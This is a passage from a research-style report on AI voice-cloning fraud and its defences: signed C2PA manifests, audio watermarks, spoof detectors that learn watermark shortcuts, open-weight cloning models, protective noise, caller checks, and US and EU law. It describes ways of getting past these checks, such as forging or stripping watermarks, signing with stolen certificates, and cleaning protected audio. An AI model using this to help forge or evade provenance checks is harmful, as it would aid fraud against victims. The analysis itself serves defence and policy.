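Signed metadata uses the same kind of signature but keeps it outside the sound. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the signed record a manifest. It contains the signature, assertions such as "an AI model generated this file", and a claim that ties the assertions together.

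When a provider releases a clip, its software computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the content. The software puts the hash in the manifest with the assertions and signs the result with the provider's private key. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, describe how a validator checks it:

1. It looks for a manifest in the file.
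2. It verifies the signature and checks that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers.
3. It computes the file's hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

Changing an assertion breaks the signature, and a manifest copied onto another recording fails the third step because the hashes differ. A forger would need the provider's private key, and querying a public detector doesn't help them find it. This is a much stronger guarantee than any watermark in Yao's tests can offer.

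A valid signature doesn't prove that the signed assertions are true. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who strips the manifest and watermark from an AI-generated picture, then signs it as a camera image with a certificate stolen from someone's device. An attacker could likewise sign a cloned voice as a microphone recording. A validator would accept it until someone reported the theft and the trust list changed. Signing on a personal computer is especially weak because the owner can alter the program that writes the assertions.

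A truthful signature can mislead too. In another of their examples, an attacker makes a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, which correctly records that AI modified the picture. A website that displays only "AI-modified" then discredits the photograph. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit is, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to mark the affected parts of an audio file. That would help if someone replaced one word in a recording, but less if they ran the whole recording through AI noise removal, because the marked region would be the entire file.

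### Why the record disappears on a phone call

Common audio files, including MP3, WAV and FLAC, can contain a manifest, according to C2PA (2024). But the manifest is separate from the audio data within the file, and software that converts the file may leave it out. Uploading a clip to a website can also remove it. Even if the manifest survives a conversion, its hash no longer matches the changed audio data.

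A phone call transmits compressed sound rather than a file, and anyone who records the call creates a new file with no link to the original. A scammer therefore doesn't have to attack the signature and can just play the clip into the phone, which Del Mastro's callers would have done anyway if they used a finished clip.

Providers can store a copy of each manifest and use a watermark to find it again. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, which are compact descriptions that a database can match against similar files. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them either the file had a valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. A recording of a phone call can't meet either condition, because its hash will differ from that of the clip the provider released. At best, the watermark would give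 an investigator a lead. Young and colleagues would show such weaker results only to forensic specialists, not to the public.

### Which companies label speech and let the public check it

ElevenLabs uses both signed metadata and watermarks. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher lists C2PA credentials among the company's existing tools and announces that it is adding SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. ElevenLabs began watermarking free users' text-to-speech in June 2026 and planned to cover all its audio within weeks. Because the company charges for voice cloning, the first phase would have missed most clones.

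| Company | Mark in its audio | Public tool for audio | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | SynthID and C2PA credentials | Yes, after signing in | Finds only its own marks; other companies' models on its site are generally unmarked |
| OpenAI | SynthID, since 31 July 2026 | Yes, on a web page and through an API | The API takes clips of up to 60 seconds and checks C2PA data only for images |
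| Google | SynthID | Yes | Finds only content from Google's tools |
| Meta | Content Seal, its own watermark | Yes | Finds only content from Meta's tools |

The Google and Meta rows come from EBU Spotlight (2026), a site of the European Broadcasting Union. Three of the four companies use SynthID, but their tools don't recognise speech generated by one another's systems. ElevenLabs confirms that its detector doesn't detect SynthID marks from Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and Google's tools can't yet read ElevenLabs' marks. A reporter with an unidentified clip therefore has to try each company's tool in turn. If the companies use separate keys, though, a key leaked from one wouldn't let a forger imitate the others' watermarks.

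When ElevenLabs' tool finds no watermark, it falls back on an older classifier. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, that classifier misses one in five unmodified files, and one in a hundred of its positive results is wrong. But it works only on speech from the company's older models, so a clone made with a newer model would probably get past both checks if it had lost its watermark.

A public detector can also help forgers, who can keep altering a recording until the tool reports a watermark. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company makes its detector public. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes some sensible precautions. The API reports "detected" or "not detected" without a score, and OpenAI limits how many files each organisation can check. OpenAI also warns developers not to treat a negative result as proof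 that a person made the recording.

Fletcher states that the SynthID mark "cannot be copied onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate", but gives no test results. Even if that is true, a forger may not need to copy a mark. OpenAI's checking page looks for signs that its tools ["processed"](https://openai.com) a file, which covers more than speech the tools generated from scratch.

### A spoof detector that learned the watermark

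Forged marks can also mislead spoof detectors that aren't designed to check for watermarks. As more providers mark their speech, developers train these detectors on fakes that carry a mark and genuine clips that don't. The mark then becomes another accidental difference that a detector can rely on to tell them apart.

Müller and Debus tested this in *The Watermark Shortcut* (June 2026). They trained two copies of AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 with the same settings, except that for one copy they added Resemble AI's PerTh watermark to every fake. They trimmed the silence from the ends of the clips so that neither detector could rely on it. The table shows the average EERs from three training runs.

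| Marks in the test clips | Detector trained without marks | Detector trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| On fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| On genuine speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| On both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The second detector made more errors than the first in two conditions, although it looks better if only the first row is considered. When the fakes lost their watermarks, the second detector missed 80% of them at its normal threshold, compared with 37% for the first. When genuine speech carried the watermark, the second detector flagged 58% of the clips, compared with 0.3% for the first.

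The last row shows how an EER can hide this problem. When both genuine and fake clips carried watermarks, the detector still flagged 58% of the genuine ones. The EER was only 17.4% because the detector scored the fakes even higher, so a threshold chosen afterwards could separate most of them from the genuine clips.

Two detectors of other designs had the same weakness, with EERs of 80.3% and 67.0% when only genuine speech carried marks. The AASIST copy trained on marked fakes also did about nine percentage points worse than the copy trained without marks on unmarked speech from two outside collections. *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already found that watermarks raise detectors' error rates. Müller and Debus's comparison points to training on marked fakes as a cause, since the detector trained without marks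 changed far less.

### The same flaw in a commercial product

Müller and Debus then added watermarks to 100 genuine English clips and submitted them to a commercial detector through its public API.

| Watermark on genuine speech | Clips flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| PerTh | 13% |
| SilentCipher | 10% |
| AudioSeal | 7% |
| WavMark | 0% |
| All four | 8% |

The unnamed vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of speech with PerTh marks, which supports the explanation. With 100 clips, the rise from 4% to 13% is unlikely to be chance, but AudioSeal's three extra clips could be. Oddly, all four marks together had less effect than PerTh alone, perhaps because the detector responds to the exact form of the PerTh signal and the other marks disturb it.

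The commercial detector caught nearly all fakes with or without the watermark, presumably because it had also learned real signs of synthesis from its much larger training set. For this product, the shortcut therefore harms honest speakers and helps fraudsters little. Ordinary processing also pushed genuine speech towards "fake" in the Proteus tests, but a watermark does so without an audible change.

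Müller and Debus fixed this simply by training AASIST on the original clips plus a second copy of the whole collection, with the PerTh watermark added to both fake and genuine speech. The watermark then no longer helped the detector tell the two apart. On unmarked clips, the EER fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarked clips. On In-the-Wild, it fell from 27.4% to 17.4%. Adding a watermark to genuine speech now changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

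They repaired only their own detector for PerTh. A vendor can make the same repair for any watermark with a public embedder, but not for one whose embedder the provider keeps secret. This limit will matter more as ElevenLabs and OpenAI watermark more of their output, because vendors will collect that speech to keep their detectors current. The providers could help by watermarking a collection of genuine speech and sharing it with detector vendors, though the collection would also help forgers.

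### Disputes over a genuine recording

Suppose an employee records a manager making a threat, and the manager obtains a copy. Someone on the manager's side could add a provider's watermark and circulate the marked version. A public tool would correctly detect the watermark, and a spoof detector that relies on watermarks as a shortcut might also label the recording fake. The two results would look independent, although both came from the same forged mark. *VoxWatermark* (2026) also warns that forged watermarks can be used to frame innocent users.

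The possibility of forgery makes a watermark much weaker evidence that a recording is fake. Suppose that a disputed recording is as likely to be real as fake, and that 30% of fakes would carry the provider's mark. If genuine recordings matched only by accident, at the 0.03% rate of the 15-of-16 rule, a recording with the mark would be about 1,000 times as likely to be fake as real. If there is also a 5% chance that someone would forge a mark on a genuine recording, it would be only about six times as likely. The 30% and 5% are guesses, but any realistic chance of forgery will matter far more than the detector's accidental error rate. That chance will be highest where someone has a strong motive to discredit the recording.

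Producing an earlier copy without the mark would help the employee, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the other side could argue that the employee had made a clone and removed its watermark. Given the removal rates in published tests, nobody could dismiss that argument on technical grounds alone.

Young and colleagues regard a digital signature on the original file as the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real recording is fake. If the employee's phone had signed the recording when it was made, with a trusted timestamp, an expert could show that the file hadn't changed since. The signature wouldn't rule out a clone played into the phone's microphone, so the court would still need to hear from the people in the room. Most people who record a threat today have no signature to offer, so courts and employers shouldn't count its absence against them.

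A provider can also check an accusation by searching its own logs. If a clip carries an ElevenLabs mark but the company has no record of generating those words, someone may have forged the mark or run a genuine recording through one of the company's tools. The provider should search its logs before it bans a customer or gives a name to the police.

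## Open-weight models and safeguards that need no provider

Some voice-cloning models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter them. They come without a consent check, a text filter or an account that someone could ban. A provider can search its logs to find out who made a clip on its service, but it has no record of clips that a fraudster makes on their own computer. A licence may forbid impersonation, but the developer can't see whether users obey it.

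Developers can build a watermark into the software, as Resemble AI does with Chatterbox. But the user controls the software and can leave the watermark out, which is easier than removing it from finished audio. For the speech collection in *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus used six open systems with the built-in watermarking turned off, because they wanted pairs of clips that differed only in the watermark.

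A provider that discovers a weakness can change its service the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The developer's main decision therefore comes before release. It can, for example, publish a model with a few ready-made voices and withhold the component that processes new ones. Once a model that can clone voices is public, the remaining safeguards are protective noise, detectors on the receiving side, and checks by the people the caller asks for money.

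### How close open models come to commercial ones

In November 2026 the American company Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini with its weights and training code. The model produces speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's clones with those of three commercial systems in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. Similarity measures how closely the clone's speaker embedding matches the sample's, on a scale up to 100. The error rate is the share of the script that speech recognition software transcribed differently.

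| System | Similarity, clean samples | Similarity, everyday samples | Errors, clean samples | Errors, everyday samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZONOS3-Mini (open) | 83.1 | 77.5 | 2.55% | 5.00% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 2.49% | 3.30% |
| ElevenLabs v4 | 82.9 | Not reported | 2.07% | 2.97% |
| Inworld TTS 2 | 71.5 | 61.4 | 2.42% | 3.89% |

The open model is level with ElevenLabs on similarity and far ahead of Inworld. Zyphra used the same similarity software to reward the model in its last stage of training, which could have inflated the scores. In a larger test covering 35 languages, that stage raised similarity on clean samples only from 83.1 to 83.4, so it probably doesn't explain the tie with ElevenLabs. On everyday samples, the same stage added more than three points, enough to account for the narrow lead over Cartesia.

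A high similarity score is also limited evidence that a clone would fool a relative. In the larger test, pairs of genuine clean recordings of the same speaker scored 70.7, well below the clones. A clone copies a single recording, including how the person happened to speak that day, but a relative would judge it against years of hearing that person speak.

The score can also penalise the emotional speech that a kidnapping scam relies on. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger open model, released in October, and compares calm and emotional readings by the same human speakers. The similarity software scored the calm reading higher than the sad one in 96% of pairs, although both were genuine. Drama 3's developers therefore left similarity out of the final training and relied on human preferences. The model scores 0.605 on one similarity test, where three other open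 models score between 0.694 and 0.729. Its error rate is lower than that of ElevenLabs v4 in nine of 24 languages, including English, so open models now differ in their strengths much as commercial ones do.

Some of these differences in accuracy are too small to matter to a fraudster. *HeyGen Voice* counted only mistakes that two automated reviewers agreed on, and found an error rate of 0.028% for the open model Qwen3-TTS, compared with 0.013% for ElevenLabs v4 and 0.079% for Cartesia.

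Open models have also improved at cloning across languages. In *RVCBench* (2026), Fish Audio S2 scored 1.00, the maximum, on a speaker-verification measure both when it generated Mandarin speech from English samples and when it generated English speech from Mandarin samples. StyleTTS 2, an open model from 2023, scored 0.21 and 0.50 on the same tasks.

Listeners' votes give a more mixed picture:

- In *Voxtral TTS* (2026), raters considered likeness and naturalness together. They preferred clones by the French company Mistral's model to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons, and in 60.8% of the English ones. Flash v2.5 dates from 2024, so this was an easier opponent than v4.
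- In *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026), 40.6% of votes on likeness went to Chroma, an open conversational model, and 42.4% to ElevenLabs. On naturalness, ElevenLabs won by 57.2% to 24.4%.

The Chroma team also compared ElevenLabs' speech with recordings of the real speakers, and listeners preferred ElevenLabs in 46 of 50 votes. These preference votes don't measure whether a cloned voice would fool someone who knows the speaker well.

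The same caution applies to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, where visitors vote blind on which of two clips sounds more natural. It rates each company's ready-made voices, not clones. In August 2026 the best open-weight model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, had 1,123 points and ranked 20th of 92, while ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 had 1,173. These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected share of votes of

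1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 50 points gives Eleven v3 about 57% of the votes in a direct comparison. The gap has narrowed since 2023. On the same list, XTTS v2, an open cloning model from November 2023, trails the ElevenLabs model of that year by 183 points, which would give ElevenLabs 74% of the votes. The August gap may be out of date, because the leading model had 1,349 points by late November, up from 1,229 for the leader in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*.

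Commercial systems thus keep some advantage in naturalness and in handling poor recordings, but little or none in measured likeness. That advantage matters more to an audiobook publisher than to a fraudster, who needs only to match the quality of the clones that fooled most of Barrington's listeners in early 2025, and probably needs less than that over the phone. Researchers at the security company NCC Group also found in 2025 that cloning a voice in real time, as a live conversation requires, takes only limited skill and money, according to Senator Hassan's letters published by the Joint Economic Committee.

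### Whether strict providers only move the fraud elsewhere

These results support an argument against strict rules for providers. If ElevenLabs and its competitors verify every speaker, fraudsters will download a model, and the new checks will burden only honest customers. The fraud would also become harder to trace.

The argument works only if nearly every fraudster switches to downloaded software. Suppose 70% of cloned-voice fraud uses commercial services, and strict checks make 60% of those fraudsters switch while the rest give up cloning. Cloned-voice fraud would then fall by 28% (0.70 × 0.40). If 95% switched, it would fall by only 3.5%. The 70% and 60% figures are guesses, and some of those who gave up cloning would carry on with ordinary scams.

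Many attackers may well stay with hosted services rather than switch to open-weight models, because a website takes minutes to use, needs no installation, and has an operator who fixes problems and updates the model. The magician who made the Biden robocall used ElevenLabs in January 2024, when XTTS v2 had been free to download for two months. ElevenLabs sounded better then, so he may have chosen it for quality as much as convenience, but quality would be a weaker reason to choose it today.

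The extra effort of running an open model may not last either. Zyphra has released a version of ZONOS3-Mini that runs in a web browser, and one skilled person can package an open model for hundreds who lack the skill. The effort is therefore more likely to deter someone planning a single fraud against an acquaintance than a gang that makes calls every day and can spread the setup work over thousands of victims.

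Knowing which tools fraudsters use now would best settle the matter, but there is little public evidence. Senator Hassan's letters describe a $35 million theft through a bank in Hong Kong, the British energy company's loss, the false emergencies in New Hampshire and dozens of similar reports to police in one county there. The letters don't name the cloning tool in any of these cases, and Arshad doesn't name one for the call to Del Mastro.

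The Biden robocall is an exception, but it was a political stunt rather than a theft, and a laboratory had a recording to analyse. Solved cases are also a biased sample, because a laboratory can recognise a well-known commercial system more easily than a privately altered model, and a provider can confirm the match from its logs. Even if every solved case were traced to a commercial service, downloaded software could still account for most of the unsolved ones.

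Police and banks could improve this evidence by keeping any audio a victim has and recording the suspected tool in a standard form. When officers seize a fraudster's computer, they could also record whether it holds cloning software or login details for a provider. A few hundred such cases would be better evidence about displacement than any comparison of voice quality.

### How protective noise works

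A speaker can add protective noise to each recording by running it through a program before posting it. The noise causes errors in the cloning system's speaker encoder, so the clone sounds like somebody else. Because the noise is added before the fraudster gets the recording, it works in principle against both commercial and downloaded models.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, use a typical version of the calculation. If *x* is the recording, *δ* the noise and *E* the speaker encoder, the program searches for the *δ* that minimises

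cos(*E*(*x*), *E*(*x* + *δ*)), with no value in *δ* larger than *ε*.

The cosine is close to 1 when the two embeddings represent the same voice and falls as they diverge. The limit *ε* keeps the noise quiet. A larger *ε* protects better but makes the recording less pleasant to hear.

A speaker needs to know something about an encoder to mislead it, just as an attacker does with a detector, but someone posting a video can't know which encoder a fraudster will later use. Kim and colleagues' method, MUTE, therefore computes the noise against two encoders at once, in the hope that noise that misleads both will also mislead a third. It puts most of the noise where the speech is loudest, because cleaning software tends to remove quiet sounds. Kim and colleagues report that the protection survives denoising and adaptive attacks. However, the results are weak evidence about phone fraud, because MUTE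 is mainly meant to spoil the lip movements in fake videos of a talking person, and the part that disguises the voice is optional.

Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, show how well the noise can work under ideal conditions. Their best-sounding method raised the equal error rates of three speaker-recognition models from between 0.01% and 6.4% to between 42% and 44%, close to guessing, while the speech kept a PESQ quality score of about 3.77. Simpler noise raised the error rates about as much but lowered the PESQ score to 2.6, so the advance is mainly in sound quality. Park and Kim had white-box access to the models, and they tested neither a cloning system nor recordings that someone had tried to clean.

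Earlier work did test defences against cloning. AntiFake (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) protected more than 95% of recordings against five speech synthesisers, including some not used to compute its noise. SafeSpeech (2025) also aims to protect people whose recordings an attacker uses to train a model, and its paper reports that it resists adaptive attackers.

### Cleaned recordings and unprotected ones

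*De-AntiFake*, also from 2025, tested attackers who clean protected audio before cloning the voice. Existing cleaning methods removed much of the protection but left distortions that still made the clones worse. The paper's own method uses the sounds of the spoken sentence to bring the cleaned recording closer to natural speech, and the resulting clones matched the victim better than those made after ordinary cleaning. The attacker doesn't need to recover the original recording exactly, only the characteristics of the voice, which the speaker has to leave audible for friends and followers.

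Attackers also gain an advantage over time. A developer can retrain a spoof detector after each new attack, but a speaker can't update the noise in a video that other people have already copied. The noise has to withstand every cleaning method and cloning model that appears while the copy exists. New models may also process the voice differently. ZONOS3-Mini can clone from a speaker embedding or from a compressed version of the sample itself, and noise computed to mislead speaker encoders won't necessarily disrupt cloning from the compressed sample. Neural codecs may also weaken the noise for the same reason they erase many watermarks.

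Even perfect noise would protect only the recordings that contain it. A fraudster looking for the voice of Del Mastro's daughter would need only one unprotected clip, such as an old video, a friend's post or a voicemail greeting. Even if all of a person's 20 public recordings were protected, noise that worked on 95% of recordings would leave a 64% chance that at least one was usable, assuming failures were independent.

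Protective noise therefore makes most sense for someone with few public recordings and control over new ones, such as a child whose parents are starting to post videos. It could also help a narrator who wants to discourage companies from cloning published samples without permission, because a company copying thousands of voices may not bother to remove the noise from each recording. A fraudster targeting a particular person has much more reason to do so.

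### Caller authentication

The other safeguards don't depend on how the voice sounds, so a better clone doesn't weaken them. Phone companies in the United States already use one, based on a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts signs the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The signature has three levels. At the highest, the signing company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At the middle level, it vouches only that it knows the customer. At the lowest, it has only passed on a call from elsewhere, such as a foreign network.

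A valid signature at the highest level is evidence that the caller hasn't faked the number on the screen. This would help if a fraudster made a call appear to come from the daughter's phone. It would have done little for Del Mastro, who was called from an unknown number, because fraudsters can sign up for a number and use it openly. They can also explain an unfamiliar number by saying that the daughter has lost her phone or is calling from a police station.

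The signature is only as reliable as the company that makes it. Lingo Telecom settled with the FCC for signing the Biden robocalls at the highest level, even though they displayed a number Kramer had no right to use. Older phone equipment can also drop the signature, so many legitimate calls arrive without one.

### Call-backs and family code words

Calling back on a number that the family already has is a stronger check, because faking a number changes what appears on an incoming call but doesn't redirect an outgoing one. If the daughter answers and says she is at work, the family knows the story is false, as happened when Del Mastro finally rang her. But an answered call proves only that someone has the daughter's phone or number. A thief who has the phone, or has persuaded the phone company to move the number to another device, could still answer in a cloned voice, though this takes far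 more work than playing a clip to a stranger.

Fraudsters more often try to prevent the call. The man who rang Del Mastro ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and kept her busy. A parent in that position may believe that hanging up will get the child killed. A second person can make the call without the fraudster noticing, which may be why he asked whether she was alone. A parent who is alone can text the daughter or a neighbour while the fraudster is still on the line. If the daughter doesn't answer, though, her silence will seem to confirm the story.

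Kimberly Hyun, the marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, recommends that relatives agree on a code word. A correct answer shows that the caller knows the secret, however the voice sounds. If the family picked one of 2,000 common words at random, a fraudster with one guess would have a 0.05% chance of getting it right, and live voice conversion wouldn't improve those odds. A pet's name would be a poor choice, because a fraudster may find it in the same videos they used to clone the voice.

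A missing code word is harder to interpret. Del Mastro never had a chance to ask for one, and a real kidnapper might also refuse to let a hostage talk. The fraudster can say that the daughter is injured or too frightened to remember, or can press a panicking parent into saying the word first. Families can prepare by also agreeing that, without the word, nobody sends money until someone has reached the daughter or the police. They should also change the word after using it on a call that others could have overheard.

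### A second approver for payments

Companies can require two people to approve a large or unusual payment, though a fake request can still fool both. If a convincing call fools 30% of employees, two who judge it independently would both be fooled only 9% of the time. But if a trusted colleague tells the second approver that the finance director has just phoned, the second approver isn't judging the call independently and may treat signing as a formality.

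In 2024, fraudsters imitated this kind of confirmation to steal from the engineering company Arup. Arshad reports that a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected that a request was fraudulent, but paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues he recognised. Everyone else on the call was fake. Several people seemed to confirm the request, but the fraudsters controlled the meeting in which they all appeared.

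The second approver therefore has to call the person who supposedly made the request, on a number from the company's own directory and not one from the message or the meeting. Fraudsters will try to talk employees out of the call by saying that the deal is secret or that the director is about to board a plane. A company can weaken these excuses by requiring the call for every payment above a fixed amount, including those requested by the chief executive, so that an employee who insists on it is following routine and not accusing the boss of being an impostor.

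## What the law and the evidence ask of providers

A company can require its finance staff to phone a director to confirm a payment, but whether a cloning service checks that the director agreed to have their voice copied depends on the service's policy and on the law. The United States has no federal rule specific to voice cloning services, so regulators have to use general consumer protection law. The European Union has a specific rule, but it covers the marking of synthetic speech and leaves consent checks to the provider.

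### Section 5 and the Rytr order

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and state laws contain similar bans. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions.

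A provider can violate Section 5 without defrauding anyone itself, because courts have long held that giving others the means to mislead the public is also a violation. The FTC ultimately took a narrow view of this theory in the case of Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. In December 2024 it banned Rytr from offering a tool that wrote customer reviews, because customers could use it to post fake ones. It lifted the ban on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

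The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier may be liable for a customer's deception: it provided deceptive marketing material, sold an inherently deceptive product, or knew (or had reason to know) that the customer would use the product to break Section 5. The agency found that none applied to Rytr. Its tool had legitimate uses, and the original complaint didn't allege that anyone had used a fake review. The unfairness claim failed for similar reasons. Chairman Andrew Ferguson had warned that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers".

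The law firm Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) describes the FTC's decision as an attempt to rule out cases that rest mainly on speculative misuse by customers. The decision reflects the view of the present commissioners and is not a court judgment, so a later commission could return to the broader theory. State attorneys general can also interpret their own laws differently.

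### Impersonation and rights in a voice

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, bans posing as a government body or a business. A fraudster who used the fake tax call from the Speechify tests would break it. The fake plea for bail from an arrested grandchild falls outside the rule, though it is still fraud under other laws.

In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have covered companies that supply goods or services when they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use them for impersonation. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition that asked the agency to resume work on the extension after it stalled. The FTC does not appear to have finished it since.

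Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, not only celebrities'. According to the Consumer Federation of America's summary, people are liable if they make someone's voice available to the public knowing that the use is unauthorised, even if it is not commercial. The Act also covers tools whose primary purpose is to produce voices without permission, but a general cloning service can argue that its primary purpose is lawful.

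The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right in federal law. Its 2025 text targets products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, so it would probably not affect most general cloning services. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Both the Act and the bill are meant mainly to protect people whose voices are copied. Del Mastro's daughter might have a claim under such a law, but her mother, who lost the money, would probably have to seek a remedy under other laws.

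### Section 230 and speech that a model generates

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover content that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify creates the speech, because the recording doesn't exist until the company's model generates it. The group relies on a 2008 case in which an appeals court denied protection to Roommates.com, a housing site that made users choose discriminatory preferences from menus, because the site had materially contributed to what made the content illegal. It also cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court allowed a claim over a speed filter that had allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. That claim concerned the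 product's design rather than anything a user had published.

Speechify could reply that it only produces the sound, since the customer chooses the voice and types the false story about bail, and the software would read any other text too. That is a good argument when a parcel scam uses a ready-made voice, because the deception is all in the words. It is weaker when the scam uses a relative's cloned voice. "Grandma, it's me" is harmless when the real grandchild says it, but the cloned voice makes it a convincing lie. The cases that the Consumer Federation of America cites all predate today's voice generators, so either side could win.

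The group also quotes a clause in Section 230 that lets states enforce laws consistent with it. The next sentence bars state claims that are inconsistent with it, so the clause doesn't settle whether Section 230 bars the claims against Speechify. Section 230 gives Speechify the least protection against the deception claims, which concern the company's own statements to its customers.

### The claims against Speechify

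The July 2026 complaint asks the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate. The table pairs the complaint's main claims about misuse with the best answer Speechify could give.

| Claim | Legal basis | Strongest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can open an account under a false name | Unfairness | The complaint identifies no victim of a Speechify clone |
| A ticked box is the only proof of consent | Unfairness | The fraudster causes the injury, and cloning has many lawful uses |
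| The ticked box looks like a safeguard | Deception | It records the customer's promise, and nobody would take it for a check |
| The script prompt accepts other words | Deception | Speechify never said that it compared the recording with the script |
| Customers can get round the paywalls | Unfairness and deception | A paywall collects money and promises nothing about safety |
| The service voices scam scripts | Unfairness | Section 230, and terms that openly disclaim systematic review |
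| Speechify offered an Obama voice | Deception and state voice laws | The lack of a visible licence doesn't prove a lack of permission |

The testers produced scam audio, but the complaint doesn't describe anyone who lost money to a clone made with Speechify, which is a serious problem for the unfairness claims. The FTC found a similar gap in the case against Rytr. Section 5 requires only that injury be likely, and fraudsters do use cloned voices. But the complaint cites the FTC's total for imposter scams, which can't show how likely Speechify's service is to cause any of them. A few scams traced to Speechify would help the complaint more than further tests.

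The second condition for unfairness is easy to meet, since a person whose voice a stranger clones may never have heard of the company. The third depends on which practice regulators weigh. Selling voice cloning has large benefits, but the benefit of selling it without checking consent is mostly a faster sign-up. The FTC weighed the benefits of Rytr's whole tool, which made some sense because the order had banned all of it. The Consumer Federation of America wants checks added to a product that would stay on sale, so it seems right here to weigh only the benefits of skipping those checks.

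Speechify would also find it hard to argue that checks cost too much, because it began requiring them of API developers in September. American courts generally don't accept a later fix as evidence of earlier fault, but they can accept it as evidence that the fix was feasible if the company disputes that.

The group argues that Speechify has known its checkbox is a weak safeguard at least since Consumer Reports published its findings. Under the Rytr order, though, a supplier is liable only if it knows or has reason to know what a particular customer will do. A general warning that some customers are fraudsters may not be enough. An investigator who found that the company had ignored repeated complaints about one account would have a much better case.

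This test gives providers a reason not to screen scripts. A provider that screens learns which customers look suspicious and may become liable if it does nothing, while one that doesn't screen can say it didn't know. Courts could reduce the advantage of not screening by finding that a company had "reason to know" whenever an ordinary filter would have caught the script.

The claim about the script is the most promising of the deception claims. Asking users to read particular words in a consent procedure suggests that software will check them. Speechify would reply, correctly, that scripts also help to collect a good voice sample, so the claim depends largely on how the company presented the prompt. The claim about paywalls is weak, partly because the complaint itself calls the download restriction "a monetization tool, not a misuse safeguard".

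The state claims over customers' clones must meet requirements of knowledge or intent. According to the complaint, Washington's law covers people who knowingly distribute a forged likeness with intent to defraud or for another unlawful purpose. That description fits the scammer far better than the software company. The Obama voice is different because Speechify offered it as its own product, under the name "Mr. President", and advertised it for pranks. If Speechify had no permission to use the voice, it can't blame a customer for choosing it.

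### The European duty to mark synthetic speech

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Narrow tools such as voice cloners may fall under this duty, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The article exempts software that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the input. A company that offers voice conversion would struggle to claim this exemption, because replacing the speaker is a substantial change.

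The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm COBALT (2026), and providers don't have to mark clips that were in circulation before August. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. In most cases, it requires signatories to use both signed metadata and an inaudible watermark. They must also offer a free detector and open it to the public if the public may hear the audio. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a signal in the file that shows which detector to use. This would spare reporters from trying each company's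 tool in turn.

The provider section of the code had 103 signatories on 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Resemble AI, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not ElevenLabs or Speechify. A company doesn't break the law by not signing, and it can show regulators in another way that it complies. ElevenLabs already uses both kinds of mark.

The law changes little for a call like the one to Del Mastro, because nobody has to check the call for a mark. The code only encourages signatories to get their detectors built into communication services. It makes spoof detectors, which need no mark, optional because Bontcheva and colleagues didn't consider them mature enough to meet the legal standard.

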